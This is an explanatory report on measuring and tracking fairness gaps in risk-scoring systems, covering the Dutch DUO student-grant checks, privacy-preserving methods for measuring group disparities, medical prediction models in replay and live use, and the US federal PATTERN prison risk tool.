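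Leaving out the unrated students gives a different result. In 2014, the rules marked 37% of rated students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 16% of other rated students. In 2019 the figures were 48% and 34%. The gap narrowed from 21 percentage points to about 14 but did not reverse.

The ratio for selection by hand also fell, from 6.2 to 3.6, but the mix of students had changed too. New university and higher professional students lost the grant in 2015, so by 2019 most grant holders were on vocational courses, and the share with a non-European background had risen from 22% to 39%. Data from two points five years apart aren't enough to work out how much of the fall came from this change and how much from the way staff chose students.

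Rounding makes some of the smaller comparisons almost useless. In 2019, staff picked about 40 unrated students, about 30 of whom had a non-European background. Because these counts are rounded to the nearest ten, the true numbers could be 35 to 44 and 25 to 34, so the share reported as 75% could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. The audit also gives a total of 2,810 students picked in 2014, but its counts by risk category add up to 3,180, and the difference is unexplained. The share with a non-European background is 63% on either count, so the main finding holds.

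### The government's response

The education minister apologised in March 2024, before the statistics office had delivered its figures. He relied on a study by the consultancy PwC, which had figures only for neighbourhoods, to conclude that the checks had involved indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. According to the education ministry's formal response, *Kabinetsreactie onderzoek naar controleproces uitwonendenbeurs*, PwC thought it likely that DUO had checked applicants from neighbourhoods with many migrant families more often than their risk scores implied. Two months later, the official totals showed a wider disparity than the estimates had suggested, as Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reported.

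In November 2024 the government decided to reverse every financial penalty from these checks between 2012 and June 2023, because DUO had obtained the underlying information unlawfully. The Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap told parliament in April 2026 that repayments had begun in September 2025 and that a new way of checking was in preparation. The Dutch technology news site Computable reports that the government set aside €61 million and that the data protection authority found DUO had never evaluated its algorithm. The statistics office could probably have produced the 2014 totals within a year or two if anyone had asked for them.

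### Searching for unequal treatment without group data

Many organisations have no statistics office to help them measure gaps between groups. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested a tool for these organisations on DUO's records in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. It is called an unsupervised bias detection tool because no one specifies which groups it should compare.

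The tool starts with all students in one cluster and a measure to examine, here whether the rules rated the student high risk. It splits the cluster in two, grouping students with similar characteristics. It then repeatedly splits whichever cluster is most mixed on the measure, until any further split would create a cluster below a minimum size.

A search like this will always find some cluster with an unusually high rate, even in random data. Holstege and colleagues therefore built the clusters on 80% of the students and tested the differences on the other 20%, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of clusters. In simulations, the two precautions together prevented false findings.

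The tool produced three clusters for the 214,599 students with a rating in 2014. The last column comes from the official totals, which the tool did not use.

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly higher professional students | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Mainly vocational students, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

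The tool flagged the cluster with the highest share of students with a non-European background, but the cluster and the group overlapped only partly. About 59% of the flagged students did not have a non-European background, and about 65% of the rated students who had one were in the other two clusters. The difference in high-risk ratings was 35 points between the flagged cluster and everyone else, but 21 points between students with and without a non-European background. A cluster's gap is therefore a poor estimate of the gap between demographic groups.

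The match is also less surprising than it looks, because the tool sorted students by education, age and distance, the same three characteristics that the rules used to score them. Its results showed that the rules gave high scores to vocational students who lived near their parents, which anyone could have read in DUO's scoring table. The link to migration background came from the statistics office's totals. Without them, someone would have had to suspect that vocational courses and short distances were more common among students from migrant families.

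Any risk score that distinguishes between people will produce clusters with different rates, so a flagged cluster is a reason to investigate, not proof of discrimination. Holstege and colleagues likewise call the tool a starting point for human experts. Finding no flagged clusters doesn't prove equal treatment either. Two students with the same education, age and distance fall in the same cluster, so if staff treat them differently because of their names, the difference averages out.

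The clusters also depend on the settings. In an earlier run, Algorithm Audit set the minimum cluster size at 25,000, and the flagged cluster contained only students on higher-level vocational courses. It excluded students on the lowest-level vocational courses, 63% of whom had a non-European background. The tool found two clusters instead of three in the 2019 records. To follow a gap over time, an organisation would have to keep the clusters from the first run and assign each new person to the nearest one, which the tool allows.

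### Secure computation, one gap at a time

If no public body has the group data, people can give it to an independent third party instead of the organisation that judges them. The third party and the organisation can then use secure multi-party computation to calculate the gap between groups without pooling their records. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, February 2026) presents a design for such a system in recruitment.

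A candidate who agrees to take part gives their gender or ethnicity on a page run by the third party. The third party turns the answer into a number and adds a random number, called a mask. It sends the sum to the company, keeps the negative of the mask, and deletes both the answer and the mask. Each side now has one "share", which means nothing alone, but the two shares add up to the answer.

In the example, a woman counts as 1 and a man as 0.

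| Candidate | Answer (deleted) | Company's share | Third party's share | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 38 | −37 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 82 | −82 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 16 | −15 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 64 | −64 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 52 | −51 | No |
| 6 | 0 | 9 | −9 | No |

1. Each side adds up its shares for all six candidates. The company gets 261 and the third party −258, so there are three women.
2. Each side adds up its shares for the three shortlisted candidates. The company gets 184 and the third party −183, so one of the three is a woman.
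3. One of three women and two of three men made the shortlist, a gap of 33 percentage points.

Real systems use much larger numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a share reveals nothing about the answer. In this simplified version, the company also has to tell the third party who was shortlisted. The full protocol avoids this by doing more of the arithmetic on hidden values. People who decline to answer get a dummy value, so the company can't tell who took part. The protocol leaves these people out of the calculation, but it could instead report their shortlisting rate as a separate "not stated" group.

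He and colleagues tried the system on the records of InfoJobs, a Spanish recruitment site where some of the team work. The system processed 1,778,532 applications from the first half of 2024 in about 46 minutes. On artificial data, its results matched an ordinary calculation to about eight decimal places. A data scientist, with help from colleagues, built it in about five months, most of which they spent joining databases and designing the dashboard.

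So computing time is not the obstacle. But InfoJobs acted as the third party itself, and the trial used only age and gender, which candidates had already given to the site. InfoJobs could have calculated the same gaps without encryption. The trial does not show whether an outside body would do the job reliably, or whether candidates would tell it their ethnicity.

The privacy guarantee also has limits. If the company and the third party combine their shares, they can recover every answer. The third party also sees each answer briefly before splitting it. Splitting answers in the candidate's own browser would prevent this. The published results can also reveal individual answers. If the dashboard shows 40 women in the morning and 41 in the evening, and only one person applied in between, the company knows that person is a woman. This could easily happen with the InfoJobs dashboard, which is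 designed for daily use and shows results for single job offers. Releasing results in batches, with a minimum number of new people in each, would reduce the risk.

The design involves a third party partly for legal reasons. He and colleagues read the AI Act's permission to use sensitive data against bias as covering only the data for training, validating and testing a model. They expected the Omnibus, then still a proposal, to keep that limit. On this reading, monitoring a live system by ethnicity needs the candidate's consent, which is rarely freely given when a prospective employer asks for it. In their design, the third party therefore asks instead, and only after the candidate knows the hiring decision, though rejected candidates may then be less willing to answer.

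A companion survey, *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026), asked job seekers in Europe which data-sharing arrangements they would accept, and its analysis covers 795 people. On a scale from 0 to 100, encryption with the data split between two bodies scored 86 and encryption alone scored 76. As places to store the data, research centres scored 77, non-profit organisations 73 and commercial companies 57.

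Participants asked to rank seven features of a scheme put privacy protection first and payment last, but payment mattered most when they chose between complete schemes. Taking part without payment scored 40, against 80 for a $5 gift card. However, payment could make consent less free. These were paid survey participants making hypothetical choices, and about three quarters had been to university, so the scores don't predict how many real candidates would answer.

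### Randomised response and the price of noise

Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, removes the need to trust anyone with a true answer. Each person tosses a coin in private. On heads, they report their real group. On tails, they toss again and report one group for heads and the other for tails. Each person therefore reports their real group with probability 0.75, so nobody can be sure which group any particular person belongs to.

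Suppose two groups are the same size, and a lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Of the people who report A, three quarters belong to A and one quarter to B, so the reported groups have approval rates of

$$0.75\times60\% + 0.25\times40\% = 55\% \qquad 0.25\times60\% + 0.75\times40\% = 45\%$$

The measured gap is 10 points, half the true gap of 20. If each report is true with probability p, the measured gap between two groups of equal size is 2p − 1 times the true gap. The monitor knows p, so it can correct the measured gap by dividing it by 2p − 1, which here means doubling it.

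Doubling the result also doubles its margin of error. Because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of people, restoring the original margin takes four times as many people. In general, the number of people needed rises by a factor of about 1/(2p − 1)².

| Probability of a true report | Measured gap when the true gap is 20 points | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 20 | 1× |
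| 0.90 | 16 | 1.6× |
| 0.75 | 10 | 4× |
| 0.60 | 4 | 25× |

Comparing false negative rates of 10% and 15% takes about 690 people with the outcome in each group, but would take roughly 2,750 with p at 0.75. The increase is much larger for small groups. If group B is 5% of the population, false reports from the majority far outnumber the true ones, and only 14% of the people who report B belong to it. The lender would then need about 17 times as many people as with true answers.

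The correction also depends on people following the coin flip. Some members of a minority may report the majority group whatever the coin shows, and the monitor would not detect this. An organisation should ask each person only once and keep using that answer. If it asked every year with new coin flips, someone could work out a person's true group from the pattern of answers.

Noise reduces accuracy far less when a trusted body holds the true answers and adds a random number to each published total. This is the usual form of differential privacy, which limits how much any one person can affect the published result. The limit is written ε, and a smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. With a standard type of noise, a count is typically off by about 1.4/ε people, or 3 people when ε is 0.5 and 28 when it is 0.05. In a group of 1,000, those errors shift a rate by about 0.3 and 2.8 percentage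 points. Tests cited by He and colleagues show a similar pattern. Fairness measures stayed reliable with 1,000 people when ε was 0.5, but needed more than 5,000 when it was 0.05.

Each new release of figures about the same people further weakens their privacy protection. Monthly figures that cover only new cases avoid this problem, whereas running totals since launch expose the earliest cases again every month. Companies use related methods. For example, Meta adds noise to its figures, and Airbnb works with anonymised data.

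### Which route suits which monitor

With these routes, the organisation doesn't have to guess anyone's ethnicity, as it does with BISG. They differ mainly in who must be trusted and how soon a gap would show.

| Route | Who can see a person's true group | Speed | Groups covered | Continuous or occasional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linkage by a statistics office | The office, which already has it | Months | Those in official registers | Occasional, or yearly by agreement |
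| Clustering | Nobody | Same day | Only clusters of recorded characteristics | Continuous if the clusters stay fixed |
| Secure computation | The third party, briefly | Same day, once people have answered | Any that enough people will state | Continuous, in batches |
| Randomised response | Nobody | Slow, because it needs more people | Large groups | Continuous if each person answers once |

The speeds apply only to selection rates, which need no outcomes.

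Linkage has a large advantage over asking people because it does not depend on their answers. The DUO totals covered all 248,650 grant holders of 2014, including those who would not have filled in a form about their background. But the statistics office could supply only what it records. It does not identify people whose grandparents were migrants, so the audit counted them as Dutch, and few official registers cover sexual orientation or religion. For those groups, secure computation is the better choice if enough people will answer.

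Clustering is easy enough to run every month between linkages, but it needs to cover the final decisions as well as the scores. At DUO, a monthly check on risk ratings alone would have missed the stage where the gap grew most, when staff chose whom to visit.

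## Studies that replay years of medical records

Hospitals record patients' sex, often their race, and what happened to them afterwards. Researchers can therefore study fairness drift without launching a model and waiting ten years. In a replay, they train a model on records up to a past date, freeze it, run it on later patients' records, and compute the gaps between groups for each quarter or year. Few people have done this, and Roy and colleagues note that most audits examine a model at one point in time.

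Because a replayed model never affected anyone's care, researchers can compare its predictions directly with what happened to patients. Every patient's outcome is recorded regardless of the score, and no alert prevented the event it predicted. Researchers can also run several versions of the model on the same patients, such as one with updates and one without, whereas a live system scores each patient with only one version.

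Nobody acts on the scores in a replay, so it can't show whether nurses respond faster to alerts about some patients than about others, or whether the alerts do any good. A replay also keeps scoring patients when staff would have stepped in and turned the model off. Davis and colleagues recall that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a change in the mix of patients raised the number of alerts from a live sepsis model by 43%, and staff temporarily disabled it.

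Stored records can also be more complete than the data that staff had at the time. If a diagnosis was added to the record only after discharge, a replay that uses it will make the model look better than it could have been in practice.

### Ten years of operations on US veterans

Davis and colleagues replayed the records of 1,739,666 operations on 1,041,947 patients at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. They used 2013 records to build three random forests, models that average many decision trees, to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models used only information from before each operation, excluding race and ethnicity, and their inputs imitated those of a risk calculator that American surgeons have used for over ten years. The team then scored every operation from January 2014 to September 2023, a period of 39 quarters.

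Each model used one cut-off for everyone, and the groups started out unequal. The table is based on 2013 records that the team had kept out of training. "Unclear" means the difference could be due to chance.

| | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate in 2013 | 1.1% | 9.3% | 2.3% |
| False positive rate | 22.5% | 32.2% | 19.0% |
| False negative rate | 18.2% | 30.6% | 27.8% |
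| Precision | 3.7% | 18.1% | 8.2% |
| False positive rate, women minus men | −12.5 points | −11.4 points | −9.3 points |
| False negative rate, women minus men | Unclear | +13.8 points | +17.9 points |
| False positive rate, Black minus White patients | −2.0 points | Unclear | −1.2 points |

Women had fewer false alarms than men, but the models missed more of their readmissions and pneumonias. One would expect both differences from a single cut-off when women have fewer complications and so tend to get lower scores.

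Much of the study tracks overall accuracy, the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly. When an outcome is rare, accuracy nearly equals the share of unaffected patients whom the model leaves unflagged. For pneumonia, accuracy was 80.8% and that share was 81.0%. A gap in accuracy between groups is therefore almost entirely a gap in false positive rates and barely reflects differences in missed cases. The pneumonia model was 9 points more accurate for women, although it missed more of their pneumonias.

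### The drift detector and the recalibrations

The team also ran a second copy of each model and corrected it whenever a two-part detector indicated that its predictions had gone wrong.

The first part is a calibration curve, which gives the actual rate of complications at each predicted risk and shifts slightly after every patient. If people with a predicted risk of 8% now have complications only 5% of the time, the curve settles at 5% for that predicted risk, and each prediction of 8% counts as an error of 3 percentage points.

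The second part, ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing), keeps a list of recent errors and repeatedly divides it into an older and a newer stretch. If the errors in the two stretches differ by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm and drops the older stretch. Davis and colleagues set it to react only when errors grow, and it does not use race or sex. The correction then uses data from the patients whose errors remain on the list, so nobody has to decide in advance how far back to look.

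After an alarm, a statistical test chose the mildest correction that would help. The options were to leave the model alone, to shift all the predicted risks, to shift and stretch them, or to bend them with a flexible curve. The first two corrections have the form

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + b\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

where a shift changes only a, and a shift with a stretch changes b as well.

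For example, a correction that lowers a predicted risk of 8% to 5% multiplies everyone's odds by about 0.6. The pneumonia model flagged patients at 3.7% or above. If that cut-off stays, the corrected model flags only patients whom the old model rated at 6.0% or above. The correction therefore works like a stricter cut-off, with fewer false alarms and more missed cases in every group. It also keeps patients in the same order of risk, so it can't help if the model ranks one group's patients poorly.

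Over the ten years, the mortality model needed two recalibrations, in 2014 and 2018. The readmission model needed six: two in 2014, one in 2017, one in 2018 and two in 2020. The pneumonia model needed four: one in 2014, one in 2016 and two in 2020. All three needed their first recalibration in the year after training, so an annual review might have come too late.

Recalibration kept the predicted risks accurate on average in all three models. It restored overall accuracy only in the readmission model, which ended up missing a larger share of cases than at the start, as usually happens with a stricter cut-off.

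### How the gaps moved

| Gap | Model left alone | Model recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | Widened | Still widened |
| Readmission, accuracy by race | Stable | Stable |
| All three, calibration by race | Mostly stable | Mostly stable |
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | Widened | Near its starting size |
| Mortality, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | Widened | No detectable effect |
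| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Narrowed | Stable |

False alarms from the pneumonia model became more common among both Black and White patients, but increased faster among Black patients. Black patients had started with slightly fewer false alarms, so the gap presumably closed and reversed before it grew. Recalibration reduced false alarms in both groups but left the new gap in place.

The readmission model's overall performance deteriorated more than that of the other two models, but its gaps by race hardly changed because performance fell about equally for Black and White patients. Whether the overall score falls or holds steady doesn't show whether a gap has opened.

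Recalibration helped most with the readmission gap by sex. When overestimated risks push more men than women over the cut-off, lowering everyone's estimated risk can narrow the gap by bringing more men back below it. For pneumonia, Davis and colleagues credit the updates in their discussion with easing the accuracy gap by sex, but their statistical test, which is better evidence, found no difference between the trends with and without updates (p of at least 0.73).

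The pneumonia model also shows that the choice of measure can change the conclusion. Its calibration gap between women and men narrowed over the decade, but only because the predictions for men got worse while those for women stayed about the same. Its accuracy gap grew over the same period. A team that tracked only calibration would have thought the model was becoming fairer, even though no one had changed it.

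A plausible but untested explanation for both changes is that the model increasingly overestimated men's risk, which would worsen their calibration and put more healthy men over the cut-off. Veterans did look sicker in their records over time. Renal failure appeared in 11.5% of cases in 2013 and 14.6% of later ones, and heart failure in 9.9% and 12.3%, while the pneumonia rate stayed at 2.3%.

Recalibration then improved predictions more for men than for women, probably because men made up 91% of cases and a pooled correction mostly fits the largest group. So in later years the calibration gap was larger with updates than without them. The larger gap is a poor reason to withhold the updates, since the gap was smaller without them because predictions for men were worse.

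These results are exploratory. Davis and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests, though they used a stricter threshold of 1%. Ten measures, three models, two ways of grouping patients and two versions of each model would make 120 tests for trends, and about one would pass that threshold by chance. The tests also look for straight-line trends, so they could miss a gap that opened in 2020 and closed a year later.

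The analysis by race covered only Black and White patients because other groups were too small, even in a data set of this size. Native Americans and Alaska Natives had 11,396 operations after 2013, or about 290 a quarter. At the average rate, about seven of those 290 would lead to pneumonia.

### Predictions that flip after an update

Updating a model can change individual predictions while every group total stays the same. Suppose a model rates 100 of the 1,000 children in each of two groups as high-risk. After an update, 10 children in group A move from high risk to low and 10 others move from low to high. In group B, 40 children move each way. The model still rates 10% of each group as high-risk, but the update has reversed the prediction for 2% of group A and 8% of group B. If doctors plan treatment around the predictions, group B gets much less consistent care.

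Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues measured such flips in childhood diabetes in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (2026). They used four American data sets with 496 participants under 20 and about 11,300 weekly observations from continuous glucose monitors. The model predicted which weeks would have more than three episodes of very high blood sugar, each lasting at least three hours. They put participants into six batches by the date of their first observation and compared four ways of updating the model from one batch to the next.

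The table gives the gap in true positive rates in percentage points. The ranking score is the probability that the model ranks a high-risk week above a low-risk one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Training data at each update | Ranking score | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap by caregiver's education | Gap by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model never updated) | 0.59–0.62 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
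| Latest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random sample of past data | 0.64–0.65 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

Training on all past data, or on a random sample of it, gave the best rankings and mostly smaller gaps. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that training on the latest batch alone consistently widens gaps. Their averages don't fully support this, because that method gave the smallest gap by sex.

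The groups are too small to show whether the gaps reflect more than chance. Each of the four data sets has six batches of about 20 children, so each comparison is between two groups of roughly ten. If the model tended to catch either all or none of a child's bad weeks, two groups of that size would differ by about 18 points on average by chance, which is as large as most of the gaps in the table. The team also averaged the sizes of the gaps without regard to their direction, so chance differences could not cancel out.

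Up to 7% of predictions flipped between one model and the next. Bilionis and colleagues counted a child's predictions as unstable if more than a fifth of them flipped across updates. Predictions were unstable for 5.2% of girls and 4.2% of boys, for 5.4% of children from lower-income households and 3.6% of others, and for 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones. The researchers took this as a sign that instability affects already vulnerable patients most. But if there were about 250 girls and 250 boys, the difference between the sexes would be two or three children.

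The measure is worth adopting because it needs no outcome data, and an organisation can compute it before an update goes live by running the old and new versions on the same people and counting the reversals in each group. A reversal may be a correction, so once outcomes arrive, the organisation should separate predictions that went from wrong to right from those that went from right to wrong.

The team also let the system withhold predictions for children unlike those in its training data, which can create another gap between groups. For 8.4% of children from lower-income households, the system gave no prediction in more than a tenth of weeks, compared with 5.3% of other children. Error rates computed only from the predictions made would not show this gap, so a monitor should also report the share of people in each group who received no prediction.

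### An early warning system in daily use

CHARTwatch has run on the general medical wards of St Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. It estimates each patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care. According to Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), senior staff assess the patient right after a high-risk alert, and nurses then check the patient every one to two hours.

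In *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model*, Colacci, Pou-Prom, Siddiqi and colleagues (2025) compared the period before launch with late 2020 to mid-2022. They grouped patients by age, sex, homelessness, and their neighbourhood's material resources and share of racialised people and newcomers. They used the neighbourhood figures as proxies for income and race, since the hospital had no reliable record of race.

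The system caught a similar share of deteriorating patients in every group. It gave more false alarms among the oldest patients, but false alarm rates did not differ meaningfully by sex, homelessness or neighbourhood. The evidence for equal detection is limited because few patients died or went to intensive care, and the team had too few of these cases to examine combinations of these groups.

The changes in care are something no replay could have found:

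- Staff recorded vital signs more often in every group, and prescribed more antibiotics.
- Steroid prescriptions rose significantly among men and among patients from better-off neighbourhoods, among others. A rise that is significant in one group and not in another does not prove that the groups differ, since the second group may simply be smaller.
- Among homeless patients, the share with a new code status order, which records whether a patient wants resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%. There was no significant change among other patients.

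The last change is much larger than any gap in the predictions. It may mean that a fixed routine after each alert prompted conversations that homeless patients had been missing. It could also mean that staff became more willing to discuss limits on treatment with homeless patients than with others. The number of orders can't distinguish these explanations, but a review of what the orders contained and who started the conversations could.

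Deaths among patients who were not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%. No single group showed a significant fall after correction for multiple tests, so the evaluation doesn't show whether the groups benefited equally. It also lacked data on how clinicians responded to the alerts.

The cause of the changes is also uncertain. A comparison of two periods can't separate a model's effect from wider trends, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026), and these periods span the start of the pandemic. The main CHARTwatch evaluation had a stronger design. It compared 13,649 general medical admissions with 8,470 admissions to specialist wards without alerts, according to the review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026). The specialist wards served as a control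 for hospital-wide trends, which the comparison of groups lacked.

### Updating a model that has changed its own records

Davis and colleagues recalibrated their models on outcomes that the models had not influenced. A hospital that retrains a live system cannot do this. When an alert leads to care that saves a patient, the alert looks like a false alarm in the hospital's records, and retraining on those records lowers the risk scores of similar patients.

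In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) estimated the size of this effect for CHARTwatch. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to judge how often an alert prevented harm, then simulated repeated retraining at a range of such rates. A rate of about 10% best matched what they had observed. At that rate, each retraining reduced the model's ranking score by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time. They did not break the results down by group, though scores would presumably fall most in any group where staff more often prevent harm after an alert.

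One remedy that Colacci and colleagues tested is to remove patients who triggered an alert but came to no harm from the data before retraining. This may reduce the distortion, but it also discards every genuine false alarm. If 100 patients trigger alerts and 20 deteriorate, dropping the other 80 leaves a set in which everyone with an alert deteriorated. The new model could then overestimate risk, especially in the group with the most false alarms, which at St Michael's was the oldest patients.

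### What a randomised trial adds

CONCERN, another hospital warning system, draws on patterns in nurses' notes. Researchers tested it in a randomised trial at four American hospitals. In *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Lee, Cato and colleagues used the trial to study two questions that replaying old records does not answer. The first was whether clinicians paid equal attention to predictions for different groups of patients. Clinicians opened the detailed prediction screen about equally often regardless of the patient's sex, race, ethnicity or language, but this is only a rough sign of attention and does not show what they did next.

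The risk of dying in hospital was 36% lower with the system than with usual care, and 58% lower (95% confidence interval 39% to 71%) for patients whose main language was not English. The difference between the two language groups has a p-value of 0.008, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to six comparisons. The reason for the difference is unknown. Perhaps an alert based on nurses' notes matters more when a patient can't easily describe symptoms to a doctor.

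The live evaluations of groups have so far been more encouraging than the replays, but they measure different things. Davis and colleagues followed gaps for almost ten years, and some changed too slowly to show up in one or two. The CHARTwatch evaluation pools less than two years of use, and the CONCERN analysis pools its whole trial. Neither tested whether gaps change over time, so neither contradicts the finding that they do. They do show that a gap in predictions is a poor guide to a gap in benefit. CHARTwatch's predictions were about as good for homeless patients as for others, but homeless patients' care changed in a way that other patients' care did not.

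A hospital can combine the two kinds of evidence by computing scores for some patients without showing the scores to anyone. The CHARTwatch team did this retrospectively for the period before launch. If a hospital continued silent scoring on a few wards after launch, it would have outcomes that the model had not altered, and it could compare those wards with the rest each year to see whether every group still benefited. But patients on the silent wards would go without the alerts, which is hard to justify once a trial has shown that the alerts save lives.

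## Government systems reviewed while in use

Under the First Step Act of 2018, the US Department of Justice must review and validate the risk score it uses in federal prisons every year and publish the results. It must also compare reoffending among similarly classified prisoners to find any unwarranted disparities between groups. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), the first of these reviews, sets out the duty. In effect, Congress chose calibration as the measure, which means that people with the same score should reoffend at the same rate, whatever their race.

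### How the prison score works

PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) scores prisoners on four scales, two for men and two for women. In each pair, one scale covers reoffending of any kind, which the reviews call general, and the other covers violent reoffending. On the men's general scale, a 28-year-old gets 28 points for his age and perhaps another 24 for a fairly long criminal record. A high school diploma takes off 2 points and having no drug problem takes off 6, which leaves him at 44, or medium risk. If he then completes two prison programmes, his score drops by another 6 points to 38, which is low risk.

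Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days they spend in programmes. Those in the minimum or low category on both of their scales can earn 15, which can add about two months of credit a year.

"Reoffending" here means an arrest, or a return to federal custody, within three years of release. The violent scales count only arrests for violence.

### Mistakes in the points

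The Federal Bureau of Prisons began scoring prisoners in January 2020. Later that year the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, hired two outside consultants to check the tool. Before they could test it for bias, they found that three sets of points and one cut-off in the published version were wrong. On the women's violent scale, for instance, a criminal record added twice as many points as it should have.

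The data behind the tool had faults too. Each day of work in the federal prison industries counted as a separate completed work programme, and joining a course counted as finishing it. When the consultants corrected the data and refitted the model, 37 of 60 weights changed. The corrected version put 10.9% of men and 9.8% of women in a different risk category. It moved 5,130 men, or 4.2%, across the line between low and medium risk. The consultants postponed the validation until the department had repaired the tool.

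The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that staff had scored prisoners by hand, and that for more than 20% of prisoners the category they recorded differed from the one a computer program calculated. Staff had entered only the final category in the database, not the total or the points for each item, so researchers had to fetch a sample of paper forms to find the mistakes. Most were in complicated items, such as the counts of disciplinary reports and programmes. Software replaced hand scoring in August 2021.

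Monitoring only rearrest rates would not have distinguished faults in the model from mistakes in filling out the forms. These mistakes could also have affected one group more than another, which is hard to check without the item scores.

### A gap that grew over five cohorts

The December 2021 review also introduced version 1.3, with corrected weights, which the department adopted in April 2022. The consultants use this version for every comparison by race. They take the people released in one fiscal year (October to September), calculate the score each would have had at their last assessment before release, and fit a regression of reoffending on score and race. The regression estimates the average difference in reoffending, in percentage points, between a group and White people of the same sex with the same score.

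The latest figures come from the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), which covers 40,293 people released in fiscal year 2019. The tool was about as accurate as in earlier years. It ranked a person who reoffended above one who did not between 74.5% and 77.6% of the time, depending on the scale and the length of follow-up. The gaps on the general scales were as follows. A minus sign means that the group reoffended less than White people with the same score, so the tool overpredicted its risk.

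| Year of release | 2014–15 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | −0.5 | −2.1 | −3.0 | −5.0 | −6.6 |
| Hispanic men | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.2 | −6.0 | −4.3 |
| Asian men | −7.4 | −8.3 | −7.7 | −5.0 | −9.3 |
| Native American men | +13.7 | +15.3 | +14.1 | +11.4 | +12.5 |
| Black women | −5.8 | −7.1 | −6.4 | −6.9 | −7.9 |
| Hispanic women | −5.8 | −5.3 | −4.4 | −4.6 | −4.4 |
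| Asian women | −9.2 | −4.0 | −3.8 | −9.9 | −9.9 |
| Native American women | +12.2 | +11.8 | +13.0 | +13.4 | +11.1 |

The first figure for Black men and the last four for Asian women could be due to chance, but the others are too large for that.

If White men with a certain score reoffended 50% of the time, Black men with the same score in the 2019 cohort did so about 43% of the time. Each extra point on the men's scale raises the odds of reoffending by 5% or 6%, so this gap corresponds to six or seven points. The man in the example lowered his score by roughly that much by completing two programmes, which moved him from medium risk to low.

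These averages understate the gap near the cut-off, where it affects people most. Among women released in 2014 and 2015, the average gap between Black and White women was 5.8 points. At the cut-off between low and medium risk, it was about 10 points, with 54% of White women and 44% of Black women reoffending.

The weights were the same for all five cohorts, so the growing gap for Black men is fairness drift in an unchanged model. The level of risk that a score stands for shifted, but how accurately the tool ranks people barely changed. The probability of ranking a reoffender above a non-reoffender went from 75.6% in the first cohort to 75.3% in the last among Black men, and from 79.7% to 79.9% among White men. Monitoring that compared only ranking accuracy between the races would have shown almost no change in five years.

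Nobody has established the cause. The institute suggests that arrest rates may have changed over time by different amounts in different groups. The pandemic may also have contributed, since the three-year follow-up of people released in 2018 and 2019 runs well past the start of 2020, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) also included a one-year follow-up of the 2018 cohort that ended before the pandemic began, and the gap for Black men was already 6.9 points.

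The violent scales err in the opposite direction for Black men. In every cohort, Black men were arrested for violence more often than White men with the same score, by 3.7 to 5.0 points. A prisoner needs a low category on both scales to earn the extra credit, so this error works in Black men's favour while the other works against them. The 2024 review gives error rates by race for each scale separately, but not for the combined category that decides the credit, so it does not show which error matters more in practice.

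### New cut-offs, old score

In April 2022 the attorney general raised the cutoff between low and medium risk on both general scales, partly to reduce racial disparities. On the women's scale, for example, the highest low-risk score rose from 34 points to 38. For men on the general scale, the false positive rate fell and the false negative rate rose, as expected with a higher cutoff. A false positive here is a man rated medium or high risk who did not reoffend.

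| | 2017 releases, old cut-off | 2018 releases, new cut-off | 2019 releases, new cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Black men | 50% | 39% | 41% |
| False positive rate, White men | 24% | 19% | 19% |
| False negative rate, Black men | 14% | 22% | 23% |
| False negative rate, White men | 28% | 38% | 37% |

The difference in false positive rates between Black and White men fell from 26 percentage points to 20, then rose to 22, while the ratio stayed at about 2.1. Fewer Black men lost credit by mistake, but Black men who would stay out of trouble were still about twice as likely to be placed in the higher categories as White men who would also stay out of trouble.

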